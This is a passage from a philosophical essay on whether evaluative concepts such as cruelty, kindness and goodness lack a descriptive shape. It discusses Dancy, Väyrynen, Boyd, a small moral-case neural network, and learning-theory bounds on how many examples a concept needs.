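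"Because of how things are" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that each wrong act is wrong because of its own descriptive features, which particularists accept. Dancy calls this relation *resultance*. One act is wrong because it is a theft and another because it humiliates someone, and he thinks there need be no way to capture all the possible grounds at once. The phrase may instead mean that all wrong acts are wrong because of the same descriptive features. That would rule out shapelessness, but it is the claim in dispute. The platitude therefore adds little to the argument from learning.

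Tsu also objects that calling acts similar is meaningless without a *metric*, a way of measuring how similar two things are. Jadeite and nephrite are similar if we measure by appearance but very different if we measure by chemistry. The objection is correct, but it applies equally to the shapelessness thesis, since the claim that wrong acts have no descriptive similarity also needs a metric. It would help both sides if learners had a metric of their own that we could examine.

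### Prototypes

Dancy's main reply to the pattern argument comes from psychology. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. She concluded that people learn most concepts by learning what is typical, rather than by finding a feature that all the instances share. A typical bird flies, sings and has feathers, and we recognise less typical birds because they are similar enough to it. Dancy suggests that a child could learn "right" in this way from typical right acts, so her success with new cases would not show that right acts have anything in common.

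Tsu thinks Rosch's results also count directly against Jackson, Pettit and Smith. If people identified both robins and penguins by a feature common to all birds, he says, there would be no reason for the difference in speed. He makes a related point using John Horty's work on default reasoning (reasoning from generalisations that have exceptions). Someone who knows the word "bird" will infer that Tweety flies when she hears that Tweety is a bird, and will take this back when she hears that Tweety is a penguin. Since some birds don't fly, no feature common to all birds would justify her inference.

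But birds are a poor example of a learnable concept without a pattern. All birds are descended from a common ancestor that was itself a bird, which sets them apart from bats and wasps. The Internet Encyclopedia's article is therefore wrong to say that birds have no common feature because penguins cannot fly and some chicks have no feathers. Most people who use the word "bird" have never thought about this ancestry, so people can learn the concept from typical examples even though all birds share a descriptive feature. The shapelessness thesis is about the things people sort, so Rosch's experiments on how people sort them do not test it directly.

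It is also doubtful that a prototype is an alternative to a pattern. Suppose a typical member of some category has six features, and anything with at least three of them belongs. Something with only the first three and something with only the last three both belong, although they share none of the six. Yet "has at least three of these six" is a short descriptive rule, as long as the six features are descriptive. Giving some features more weight or raising the threshold would still leave a finite rule. If people learn "right" by comparing new acts with typical ones in this way, then they learn a descriptive pattern, more or less as Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim.

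Dancy could reply that the comparison does not follow a fixed formula. He stresses that a prototype is a real, concrete example, with many features that nobody has marked as relevant or irrelevant. A person who compares a new act with it has to see which resemblances matter this time. For instance, a surprise party resembles a cruel exclusion because the host invites everyone else and tells the guest of honour nothing. Only someone who already understands cruelty well will see that these resemblances don't count here. Väyrynen has argued that moral principles are useful here because they help people ignore misleading similarities. Whichever of them is right, similarity to typical cases does not by itself explain how the learner knows how to classify a new case.

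"Right" may also not work like "bird". The Internet Encyclopedia's article says that the reply depends on this analogy and that nothing has yet established it. Typical birds are easy to describe, but the right acts of an ordinary day are as varied as paying for bread, returning a greeting and not reading someone else's post. Killing in self-defence can also be right, and it hardly seems to count as right because it resembles these. Prototypes seem better suited to "cruel", since most people could quickly think of a typical case.

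### Networks trained on moral cases

Artificial neural networks seemed to offer particularists a more exact model. These are programs in which layers of simple units pass numbers to one another. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units until the network gives the desired answers to a set of examples. The philosopher Paul Churchland has argued since the late 1980s that such a network learns by arranging cases in a space, with the cases it treats alike close together. Andy Clark suggested in the 1990s that moral expertise might take this form and be too rich to put into sentences. Dancy thought networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without using moral principles.

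Guarini built a neural network to find out, and described a version of it in 2013. The network is tiny by today's standards. Its inputs are short descriptions in which one of two people, Jack and Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die, with six possible motives and eight possible consequences. It receives each description one phrase at a time, and its 24 hidden units, which lie between input and output, combine each new phrase with a record of what came before. A single output unit then gives 1 for permissible or −1 for impermissible. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others.

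Some of the cases resemble Judith Jarvis Thomson's example in which you wake up to find that someone has connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to treat allowing someone to die as permissible if it frees the agent from an imposed burden, and killing someone for the same purpose as impermissible. The training set had only four cases of each sort, but the network classified all 33 test cases of each sort the same way as the training cases.

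Guarini then examined the hidden units. Their 24 values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, and he used a standard statistical technique to find the directions in which the points vary most. Permissible and impermissible cases separated along the direction of greatest variation. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people moved a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and relief from extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end. The network acquired a metric of similarity as a by-product of learning the verdicts, without being given any information about which cases were similar.

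Guarini looked closely at one case of killing to escape a burden. The network's output was "impermissible", but by one measure of distance the case lay nearer to the permissible cases in the hidden space. When he replaced "kills" with a meaningless input, the output changed to "permissible". His explanation is that killing always counts against an act and freedom from a burden always counts in its favour, but how much each counts can vary. He calls such a rule a *contributory standard*. In one of his examples, killing counts against the act both in a bank robbery and in a just war, but planning makes it count more against the robber and may make it count less in the war, because it stops the killing from getting out of hand.

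From this he argues against *extreme holism*, the view that features have no tendency to count for or against an act outside a particular context. A learner who believed this could not apply anything learned from old cases to new ones, and would have to store the verdict on each case separately. Guarini had already raised doubts about Dancy's appeal to networks in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010). Dancy shares the worry about learning, and partly for that reason he accepts a more moderate holism, on which features have default tendencies that a context can reverse.

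The argument proves less than Guarini thinks, because learners can carry over more than the tendencies of single features. For example, suppose a landing light has a switch at each end of the stairs and is on when exactly one switch is up. Putting the upstairs switch up has no tendency to turn the light on, since half the time it turns it off. Yet a child learns how the switches work in a few minutes, and she can then predict the light even when the weather, the carpet and the people on the stairs are all different. So learning does not require features with a fixed or even a default direction, but it does require some regularity that continues from old cases to new ones, and that part of the pattern argument still holds.

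A network's success on new cases is good evidence of a regularity connecting the descriptions with the verdicts, even if nobody can state it. Dancy denied that such a network has found a descriptive pattern, because two networks can be equally good at a task while having quite different connection strengths, so no particular arrangement of strengths is the pattern. Nancy Salay replied in 2008 that this is like arguing that there are no telephone numbers because they can be written in both Roman numerals and binary code. Salay also claimed that without a pattern a network could never settle down during training. This is not quite correct, because a big enough network can memorise verdicts as disorderly as those in the scrambled column of the guest-list table. But it cannot get new scrambled verdicts right more often than chance, so success on new cases is the evidence that matters.

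A trained network is also a finite object. Its connection strengths amount to a rule that takes descriptions and returns verdicts. The rule may contain billions of numbers without being informative to a reader, but it is not an infinite list like *L*, and it applies to cases nobody has labelled. If a network learned "cruel" from purely descriptive inputs and applied it as well as people do, this would support Jackson, Pettit and Smith against anyone who thinks no finite rule could match people's use of the word.

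A pattern that exists only in a network's connections might not trouble every particularist. Cullity reads the case for shapelessness as relying only on the claim that no descriptive concept we *have*, and no finite combination of them, matches an evaluative concept. He thinks it is hard to see how anyone could show that a matching concept *could* not exist. If shapelessness concerns only the concepts we have, it is consistent with such a pattern. Similarly, Guarini counts a standard as usable only if its conditions are short enough for a person to use in practical reasoning, and a few billion numbers would certainly fail that test.

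Guarini's own network is not the decisive example, because much of the moral sorting was done before it was trained. Its inputs include phrases about innocent people and imposed burdens, and "innocent" is arguably an evaluative word. Guarini had also already chosen the morally relevant features, so the network did not have to learn that a motive is relevant and the colour of Jill's coat is not. Every test case also used the same small set of phrases as the training cases.

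Even a perfect network may not establish that cases of cruelty are really similar. They would lie close together in its hidden space, but only because training rewarded the network for giving them the same answer. Jadeite and nephrite, the two minerals called jade, would also end up close together if we trained a network to answer "yes" to both. A defender of shapelessness could say that the network has learned several unrelated patterns and attached one label to all of them. To rule this out, we would need to know how the network handles a kind of cruelty unlike any in its training, where it should fail if it has learned only unrelated patterns.

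### How far competence reaches

The same question arises about people, whose brains are finite too. The pattern argument rests on our competence, so it can support a pattern only where we are competent. Most of us judge cruelty reliably in playgrounds, kitchens and offices. We are much less reliable about factory farming, or about whether it would be cruel to tell a dying man the truth, and thoughtful people still disagree about such cases after years of argument. Our success in everyday cases does not show that the finite rule we learned from them gives the correct verdict on these harder ones, or that any finite rule does.

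Jackson, Pettit and Smith want a stronger conclusion, one that covers every act to which a moral word correctly applies. They could say that reflection gradually extends our competence to the hard cases, and that this is possible only because the pattern was already there to follow. A particularist can say that through reflection we sometimes recognize a new kind of cruelty, which resembles the familiar kinds only in being cruel. Our success with ordinary cases is compatible with both accounts. It shows that something enables us to judge new cases from old ones, and that a child who learned only a list of verdicts would not have learned the word. It also makes a finite descriptive rule likely for the ordinary cases, provided that the child's evidence was descriptive. If she relied partly on her own sympathy or on other people's evaluative words, the rule she learned may be one that a learner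 without them could not find.

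## Is the lack of a descriptive shape special to evaluation?

Few people could define a horse, though most children can recognise one. Philosophers have struggled to state necessary and sufficient conditions for being a horse, or even for being red, in terms that someone could understand without already having the concept. Nobody takes this difficulty to show that horses are a special case. Väyrynen argues that people's inability to say what cruel acts have in common may be an instance of the same difficulty, and that philosophers have read too much into it.

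### Resisting description without being evaluative

The argument starts from outrunning, which is an outsider's inability to use past cases of cruelty to work out which new cases are cruel. Defenders of shapelessness explain this by supposing that cruel acts share no descriptive feature. Väyrynen thinks a less specific explanation is enough, namely that nobody can say what cruel acts have in common using only terms that a person could understand without understanding "cruel".

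This explanation works whether or not "cruel" is evaluative. If it is not, all cruel acts share a descriptive feature, namely being cruel, but it may be impossible to express this feature in other words. If "cruel" is evaluative, a descriptive account of cruel acts has to avoid the word, so there is no such account unless cruel acts can be described without it. An outsider would fail for the same reason in both cases.

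Väyrynen gives another example, "painful", which he does not count as evaluative. Working out which things are painful seems to require understanding the word. He also mentions morphology, the study of the forms and structures of organisms. An embryo may develop normally after biologists disable one of its genes, because other genes do the same job, but removing a few of its cells may badly disrupt its development. So a structure can play the same part in development even when its underlying genes and molecules vary, and biologists may have no way to say what all its instances share except in morphological terms.

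These examples differ in how much they prove. "Horse" is hard to define, but descriptions of past instances seem to be enough for applying it to new ones, since someone who had never heard the word could look at ten photographs of horses and pick out an eleventh. "Painful" is closer to "cruel", but people who regard suffering as evaluative, as Roberts expects her allies to do, could refuse to count it as a non-evaluative example. The morphological terms are clearly not evaluative, but the descriptions that fail to capture them concern only genes and molecules. McDowell's outsider, Theo, is apparently not limited to such a narrow range of descriptions, and McDowell's supporters think he would still fail.

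The explanation itself also faces a difficulty, because people can say a good deal about cruelty without the word "cruel" if they may use other evaluative words. If Elstein and Hurka are right to explain cruelty partly in terms of evil, there is an account of it that doesn't use "cruel", so the lack of such an account can't explain outrunning. Väyrynen would have to say that "cruel" resists description because "evil" does, and that the most basic evaluative words resist description in any other terms. He says something similar about thin concepts, but this would not make evaluation special, because other groups of words can also be explained only in terms of one another. We can explain "surprised" fairly well with "expect" and "believe", but it is hard to see how anyone could explain it without mentioning mental states.

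Väyrynen uses such comparisons to set a dilemma for people who draw large conclusions about ethics from shapelessness. If other concepts are shapeless in the same way, shapelessness should have equally large consequences elsewhere, and it seems not to. Beliefs may have nothing in common that can be stated without psychological terms, but philosophers of mind can accept this and still think that every belief is physical. Donald Davidson, for example, held that each mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect mental and physical descriptions. If only evaluative concepts are shapeless, something about evaluation should explain why. But the usual evidence for shapelessness is outrunning, which seems to have a more general explanation.

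In the case of the mind, some physicalists hope to identify each kind of mental state with a kind of physical state, and they would have good reason to worry if beliefs had nothing physical in common. Väyrynen admits this, but he doubts that shapelessness is the best argument against these physicalists. We should therefore expect shapelessness in ethics to be a problem for reduction, though perhaps for nothing else.

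### What might make evaluation different

Roberts could answer that "horse", like her own example "animal", has a descriptive shape at its own level, while the shape of "cruel" is evaluative. But this contrast is not very informative, because we have to classify cruelty as evaluative before we can say whether its shape is descriptive. We therefore can't use shapelessness to decide which concepts are evaluative.

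Philosophers also disagree about which terms are evaluative. Väyrynen thinks words like "selfish" may not be evaluative in meaning, and that people may just typically use them to convey evaluations. Kirchin holds that thick concepts are as evaluative as "good", and sees a huge grey area between the evaluative and the descriptive. He suggests that "macabre" and "grotesque" can count as evaluative, and perhaps even "similar" and "relevant".

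Dancy and David Wiggins, whose views are similar, instead treat evaluative concepts as leading examples of *interest-relative* concepts. The point of such a concept comes from some human interest, and nobody can grasp its extension without engaging with that interest. Väyrynen presumes that "funny" and "tasty" belong to this class, and perhaps "car" and "knife". He objects that morphological terms reflect no such interest and still cannot be fully captured by descriptions in other terms. "Knife" suggests a further problem, because a visitor with no use for knives could learn to tell them from spoons by watching what people cut with. A learner sometimes only has to observe the interest that gives a concept its point.

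Roberts also suggests that people can't settle evaluative disputes by fiat. Two people who argue over whether a man is tall can agree to count anyone over 180 centimetres as tall, which ends the argument. Two people who argue over whether bullfighting is cruel might agree to list it as cruel in a survey, but they would still disagree. Väyrynen suspects that both disputes are ordinary disagreements about which standard is appropriate. The difference seems real, but it concerns what would settle a dispute, not whether cruel acts share a descriptive feature. A utilitarian, for example, thinks that nobody can make an act right by fiat, but also that all right acts share a descriptive feature.

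McDowell could accept that outrunning is everywhere. He already thinks that even arithmetic depends on shared responses, so he may be willing to draw the same conclusions about arithmetic as about ethics. Väyrynen discusses this reply under the name *quietism*, the view that a practice should be judged only by its own standards and needs no outside justification. He argues that shapelessness does not support quietism. Quietists usually want to allow for a modest realism, but anti-realists can also accept that evaluative words have extensions with no independent similarity. Likewise, even if biologists' classifications cut across the genetic ones, it would remain an open question whether biology needs an outside justification.

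He adds that if this answer fails, people who draw large conclusions from shapelessness must accept quietism about a great many subjects, which few of them besides McDowell seem to want. Their conclusions would then also seem to rest mostly on quietism, since someone who already believes that ethics needs no outside justification has little need to show that cruelty is shapeless.

### Three ways to lack a common feature

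"Nothing in common" can describe different situations. One is *multiple realisation*, in which things of a single kind have nothing in common at some lower level of description. Pain is the standard example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* recounts, Putnam pointed out in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly, and that a robot might feel pain without a brain like ours.

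Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974) extended the argument to sciences other than physics, with money as its main example. People pay with wampum, dollar bills and cheques, so a physical description that covered every payment would be "wildly disjunctive". Economists can still make useful generalisations about payments, such as Gresham's law that bad money drives out good. Fodor expects these generalisations to have exceptions, because the physical processes behind them vary so much. Economists could avoid the exceptions by recognising a separate kind of payment for each physical process, but they would then have no generalisations left.

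All pains have something in common at a higher level, and so do all payments. According to functionalists, pains share typical causes, such as injury, and typical effects, such as crying out and wanting relief. There may also be lower-level patterns within narrower groups. David Lewis suggested that pain could be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs, just as the winning lottery number can be different each week. Temperature does vary in this way. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but in a solid it is something else, and even a vacuum can have a temperature.

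*Family resemblance*, which Wittgenstein saw among games, is a looser arrangement. Shawver's *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* reproduces his examples. Many games have winners, but patience has no competing players, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it isn't trying to beat anyone. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but involves little skill. Wittgenstein compares the concept to a thread whose strength comes from overlapping fibres, none of which runs the whole length. He says it is only playing with words to claim that games share the disjunction of all their common properties. He would presumably have said the same about Jackson's infinite list.

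McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, objects that real families are a poor comparison. Relatives look alike because they share genes, whereas Wittgenstein thinks nothing comparable lies behind the similarities between games. McGinn also accepts Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as, roughly, voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. If Suits is right, Wittgenstein's example does have a common feature, and people used the word "game" for centuries before anyone stated what that feature was.

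Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, describes a third arrangement, the *homeostatic cluster*, in which causes keep a group of features together. Biological species are his main example. Each member of a species has most, but not necessarily all, of a long list of traits. The traits occur together partly because the animals interbreed. No definition settles every case, and Boyd thinks a good theory should predict this, because new species evolve through intermediate populations. A sharper boundary would be artificial and would hide how evolution works. He says much the same about health, where medical research can settle some doubtful cases but leaves others vague.

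The usual examples of cruelty look like multiple realisation. A kick, a tease and a missing invitation have almost nothing in common physically, just as wampum and a cheque have almost nothing in common physically though both are money. But in each example of cruelty, someone suffers or loses out, and the person responsible may either want this or not care. The examples' physical variety is no evidence against this kind of psychological similarity.

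Whether an act is cruel does not always seem to depend only on the agent's psychology, however. A judge who sends a murderer to prison and a dictator who sends a critic there may be equally unmoved, but only the dictator seems cruel. The obvious explanation is that the critic did not deserve prison, and "deserve" is an evaluative term. So cruelty may combine a multiply realised psychological pattern with a condition about desert or justification. If so, whether cruelty has a descriptive shape depends largely on whether desert or justification has one. Boyd's clusters also seem to fit cruel people better than cruel acts. Someone who enjoys other people's distress may also choose weak victims and ignore their pleas, and these habits may reinforce one another, but a single cruel remark need not involve such habits.

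"Good" is harder to place because it applies to so much. Any three things have overlapping similarities, including a good knife, a good joke and a good friend, so family resemblance alone gives us no reason to exclude anything. Moral goodness is more promising. Boyd proposes that it is a homeostatic cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, including friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation these support one another, and mutual respect, democracy and education help to hold them together. On this view, acts and policies are good to the extent that they promote the cluster or whatever sustains it.

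If Boyd is correct, good acts are alike in what they tend to promote, although no analysis of the word "good" would reveal this. Moral goodness would then have a descriptive shape, provided that we can identify the important needs without evaluative words, which is a substantial condition. In some slave-owning societies, the leisure, learning and political freedom of the citizens probably supported one another, and slavery helped to sustain all three. To explain why this cluster was not simply good, we have to say whose needs matter and how much. Boyd's account also relies, as he acknowledges, on optimistic claims about human potential, because there would be no cluster if friendship, art and independence usually undermined one another.

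Another objection concerns what the word "good" refers to. Boyd thinks it refers to the cluster because the cluster causally influences how people use the word. His critics imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "good" much as we do but a different property influences them. The theory seems to imply that they are talking about something else, yet if we called an act good and they denied it, we would seem to disagree. "Horse" doesn't raise this problem, because if the animals called "horses" on another planet were a different species, we would readily agree that the word meant something different there. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* defends the theory by appealing to a condition about knowledge as well as causation, which the critics tend to overlook. Roughly, what people say with the word must tend to be true of the property.

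### Non-cognitivism, naturalism and particularism

Shapelessness would refute Hare's version of non-cognitivism, because he thought each evaluative word had a descriptive meaning that picked out the things it applies to. It would not refute non-cognitivism in general. Gibbard allows that evaluative words may designate natural properties as well as express attitudes, and Väyrynen points out that someone with this view need not suppose any other words express the same properties. Roberts thinks the remaining question, which she considers undecided, is whether a non-cognitivist can explain how people apply a shapeless concept rationally rather than arbitrarily. She also thinks shapelessness is no obstacle for error theorists, who think that people who make evaluative judgments are trying to state facts, but that there are no such facts.

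How shapelessness affects naturalism depends on the kind of naturalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* distinguishes the claim that moral properties are natural from the claim that moral statements are synonymous with complicated statements in the natural sciences. Shapelessness rules out the second claim, at least if the scientific statements would pick out a real similarity. It also rules out identifying goodness with pleasantness, even if the identity is meant as a discovery and not as a truth about what the words mean. It does not rule out the view that goodness is a natural property that only evaluative words express.

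Boyd's naturalism shows how limited the threat is. He thinks that goodness is probably a physical property but denies that it must have a physical definition, so he can accept that good things have no common feature that can be described in physical terms. He would have more trouble with the full shapelessness thesis, since human needs may give good things a common feature that can be described in psychological terms. A naturalist who does want a reduction can give a reply that Väyrynen associates with Peter Railton. She can say that we are wrong about some of the things we call good, and that the rest will fit a descriptive pattern once we correct these mistakes. Outrunning is weak evidence against her because it depends on the verdicts she proposes to revise.

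Roberts thinks that shapelessness leads to both holism about reasons and particularism. She argues that if tactful acts have no descriptive shape, we cannot state a useful general principle about what an act must be like to be tactful, and have to judge case by case. But suppose that an act is wrong if and only if it is a lie, a theft or a killing, and that these have nothing in common besides being wrong. Wrong acts would then have no unifying descriptive similarity. Yet each of the three features would always count against an act, contrary to holism, and three short principles would cover every case. Roberts could reply that the three principles together are a descriptive match for wrongness, so wrongness is not shapeless in her sense. But then she has made the absence of such principles part of the definition of shapelessness, and examples of varied tactful acts are much weaker evidence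 that tact is shapeless.

Väyrynen adds that shapelessness is compatible with principles that have exceptions. It may be true that, all else equal, humiliating someone is cruel and starving an animal is cruel, even if the two are not really alike. Particularists can answer that a person needs to understand cruelty to know when all else *is* equal. This is a reasonable worry about using such principles, but it does not show that there are none. Economists also rely on generalisations whose exceptions they cannot list in economic terms.

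### What context can settle

In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, Väyrynen doubts the common assumption among philosophers that if the descriptive part of a thick concept leaves its extension open, an evaluation must settle the rest. The meaning of "rude" requires a rude act to have something to do with causing offence, but not every offensive act is rude. Something else has to determine which ones are, and it could be the context in which someone uses the word. Context does this for "now", which picks out a different time on each occasion even though every English speaker knows what it means.

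"Old" is a closer comparison. A redwood that counts as old may have lived thousands of times longer than a bumblebee that counts as old, so there is no age that all old things share. But in a conversation about redwoods, all the redwoods that count as old have reached some minimum age. Väyrynen thinks "selfish" is similar. Suppose selfishness is preferring one's own happiness to a greater amount of happiness for others. The context determines how much greater that amount must be, and everyone who exceeds the threshold shares a feature we can state without evaluative words.

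Some words require several standards at once. People may disagree about whether a good philosopher needs clarity more than originality, but a hiring committee sometimes agrees on the qualities it wants and roughly how to weigh them. In that context, the candidates who count as good philosophers are descriptively similar, at least if we can describe clarity and originality without evaluating them. Väyrynen concludes that many evaluative words probably have a descriptive shape within a context, though he leaves open how context works for words such as "morally good".

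This is convincing for "selfish" and for hiring, but less so for "cruel". In the village where everyone regards jeering at a man with a stammer as harmless fun, the jeering is presumably not cruel by the local standard. If that standard determined what "cruel" applies to, the villagers would be right by their own standard, and a visitor who called the jeering cruel would just be using a different one. Väyrynen can say that people may dispute which standard is appropriate, but then we need to know what makes a standard appropriate. The natural answer is that it counts the right harms as serious, which is an evaluation.

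### Learning without a definition

Children learn the word "horse" without being given a definition. Wittgenstein says that we would explain what a game is by describing some games and adding, "This and similar things are called 'games'", and he doubts that we know any more about it ourselves. This method works well for horses because their features usually occur together. Children who attend to different features, such as the mane, the long face or the way horses run, will still agree about nearly every animal they meet. A concept can therefore lack a definition and still be learnable from descriptions.

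Multiple realisation does not make a concept unlearnable either, as long as the learner's descriptions include the level at which the instances are alike. Chemical analyses of the brains of twenty species might teach her very little about which animals are in pain, but a record of what had injured each animal and how it behaved would teach her much more. To learn cruelty, she would need to know what people did, felt and wanted, and this might be enough for most kicks and taunts. But the judge who imprisons a killer and the dictator who imprisons a critic could want and feel the same things. To tell them apart, she would have to learn from other examples that killing someone can justify a prison sentence and that criticising a dictator cannot. She would have to do the same for every other reason people punish one another.

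## How many examples a concept without a simple description needs

One short rule might cover all the reasons that justify punishment, or the learner might have to find them out one by one. Computational learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, offers a way to calculate how many examples she needs. But the answer depends on what "no descriptive pattern" means, and it could mean at least four things:

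- No finite rule in descriptive terms gives the right verdict on every possible act.
- There is a finite rule, but it is hardly shorter than a list of all the cases.
- There is a short rule about a combination of features, but no single feature makes an act any more likely to be cruel.
- The rule is long in the learner's vocabulary but short in some other vocabulary.

Only some of these possibilities would make cruelty shapeless. On Väyrynen's definition, cruelty is shapeless if cruel acts share no real descriptive similarity, and the lack of any finite rule would be strong evidence of that. A very long rule is harder to interpret, because its entries may have nothing in common or may together describe one intricate pattern. If a short rule about a combination of features fits all cruel acts, then cruelty has a descriptive match and only looks shapeless to people who examine the features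 one at a time.

If a concept has a short rule only in some vocabularies, whether it is shapeless depends on which ones. If a rule for cruelty is long in terms of limb movements but short in terms of intentions, cruelty is not shapeless. But if the short rule needs an evaluative word like "undeserved", cruelty may have only the evaluative shape that Roberts describes.

### Ten questions about a party

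If the descriptions of the guest-list cases answered ten yes-or-no questions instead of three, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible cases. A concept gives each case a yes-or-no verdict, so there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ ways a concept could sort the cases, a number with 309 digits. Yudkowsky does the same calculation in *Magical Categories*, an essay on artificial intelligence, for black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 dots. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, and 2^(2⁶⁵⁵³⁶) ways to sort them into two groups.

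Every column of 1,024 verdicts has a finite rule, even if that rule is just a list of the cases judged cruel. A concept can lack a finite rule only if there is no limit to the features or measurements that could matter. This is why the defenders of shapelessness whom Kirchin discusses need there to be infinitely many ways of being kind.

But almost none of the columns has a short rule. Suppose we write rules as strings of 0s and 1s, in a language of our choice. Copying out a column in full takes 1,024 digits. There are fewer than 2⁹²⁴ strings shorter than 924 digits, so fewer than one column in 2¹⁰⁰ has a rule more than 100 digits shorter than the full copy. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) applies a similar counting argument to a simplified language model, which uses components called attention heads to combine information from different parts of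 its input. For almost all yes-or-no concepts, the number of heads the model needs grows nearly as fast as the number of cases.

These theorems are about all possible concepts. They don't make it likely that cruelty has no short rule, because the concept of cruelty wasn't chosen at random from the 2¹⁰²⁴ columns.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose the learner starts with a set of rules, *H*, that includes the correct one. She sees random cases with their correct verdicts, and then adopts any rule in *H* that fits all of them. Schapire and Cofer (2018), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, prove how many cases are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, she will misjudge no more than a share ε of new cases from the same source, provided that the number of examples *m* satisfies

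*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)),

where |*H*| is the number of rules in *H* and ln is the natural logarithm.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it misjudges more than a share ε of cases. The chance that a bad rule fits one random example is less than 1 − ε, so the chance that it fits *m* of them is less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |*H*| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |*H*| × e^(−εm). The formula gives the number of examples that brings this chance down to δ.

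Suppose we allow 5 per cent error and a 5 per cent risk of misleading examples, so that ε = δ = 0.05. Some rules are *conjunctions*, such as "it is cruel if the host invites everyone else and the colleague did not ask to stay off the list". For each question, a conjunction can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer, so ten questions allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions. A conjunction that is wrong in more than 5 per cent of cases has less than one chance in a million of fitting 280 random examples, so the chance that any such conjunction fits them all is less than 5 per cent.

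The table gives the same calculation for other sets of rules. A *parity* is a rule under which an act is cruel if an odd number of certain features are present.

| Rules the learner considers | Number of rules | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parities | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 199 |
| Conjunctions | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 280 |
| Up to three conjunctions joined by "or" | at most 3³⁰, about 200 trillion | 720 |
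| All possible columns | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 14,256 |

The last figure is larger than the number of cases, which is possible because random examples repeat and because the formula gives a sufficient number, which may be far more than the learner needs. If all 1,024 cases are equally common, a learner who remembers every case she sees and guesses the rest will reach 5 per cent error after about 2,400 examples. But by then she has seen nine-tenths of the cases, so she has memorised the column and not really learned anything from it.

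The third row is like Kirchin's list of kind acts, which has three combinations of features. Each further entry on such a list raises the number of examples needed by only about 220. The entries may have nothing in common except that acts which fit them are kind. If so, kindness is shapeless on Väyrynen's definition, yet someone could learn it from a few hundred examples.

The formula also doesn't depend on how simple the individual rules are. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a small set of only complicated rules has the same guarantee as a small set of simple ones. If a learner had a shortlist of 59,049 scrambled columns that included the correct one, 280 examples would be enough. A child who shares other people's emotional reactions may have something like a shortlist for cruelty, which an outsider such as Theo lacks. This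 is only an analogy, since nobody knows what rules a child considers or how many.

Someone who considers too many rules risks choosing one that fits the examples only by luck. Schapire once labeled the numbers from 1 to 30 yes or no by flipping coins and asked his students to guess the labels. There was no pattern to learn, yet the guess that best matched the first ten labels got only two of them wrong. It got four of the next ten wrong. Similarly, someone who tries enough descriptions on ten kind acts will find one that fits them all, whether or not kindness has a descriptive pattern.

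### No free lunch

A cautious learner might consider every column, so as not to exclude the correct one. If she has seen all but two of the 1,024 cases, four columns still fit, as with the two missing cases in the smaller table. Whatever she predicts for the last two cases, both predictions are right under one of these columns, both are wrong under another, and exactly one is right under each of the other two. Averaged over the four columns, she gets half of the unseen cases right. The same is true for any number of unseen cases.

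Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert, who proved some of the best known in the 1990s, concluded that all learning methods are equally good on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that in taking this average, Wolpert treats every column as equally likely. This already assumes that past cases are no guide to new ones, and he gives no good reason for that assumption. They accept the weaker conclusion that any method relying on data alone will fail in some situations where another method would succeed. Every such learner therefore has an *inductive bias*, something that makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same examples.

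The theorems apply to horses as much as to cruelty, so they don't show that cruelty is especially hard to learn. They do show that descriptions alone are not enough, since the learner also needs a bias that happens to suit cruelty. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, considers a machine that learns what courage is from labelled examples, and argues that the biases that make such learning possible need a moral justification. This seems right for some biases. If a designer limits the learner to rules that ignore the victim's feelings, that is a bad moral decision. A preference for short rules is not so obviously a moral matter, although it could still lead to bad verdicts.

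How well a neural network handles new examples can depend heavily on biases that nobody wrote down. In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues describe, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels almost perfectly. Such a network can represent so many rules that the formula gives no useful guarantee. Yet the same networks, trained on the correct labels, did well on new pictures.

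Many researchers think this is because training favours simple rules. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) partly supports this view by showing that keeping a network's connection strengths small strongly biases it towards rules that a short computer program can carry out. But which rules have short programs depends on the programming language, much as whether "green" or "grue" has the simpler definition depends on one's starting vocabulary. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of a single rule with success on new cases. If a network learned to recognise cruelty, we could conclude that its biases suited cruelty, but not that cruelty is simple in any sense familiar to people.

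### Parity as an extreme form of holism

A landing light with a switch at each end of the stairs follows a parity, since it is on when an odd number of switches are up. A parity with several relevant features is the most extreme form of holism about reasons, because changing any one of them always reverses the verdict. If cruelty were a parity of this kind, no single feature would tend to make acts cruel, because each would be present in exactly half of the cruel cases and half of the others.

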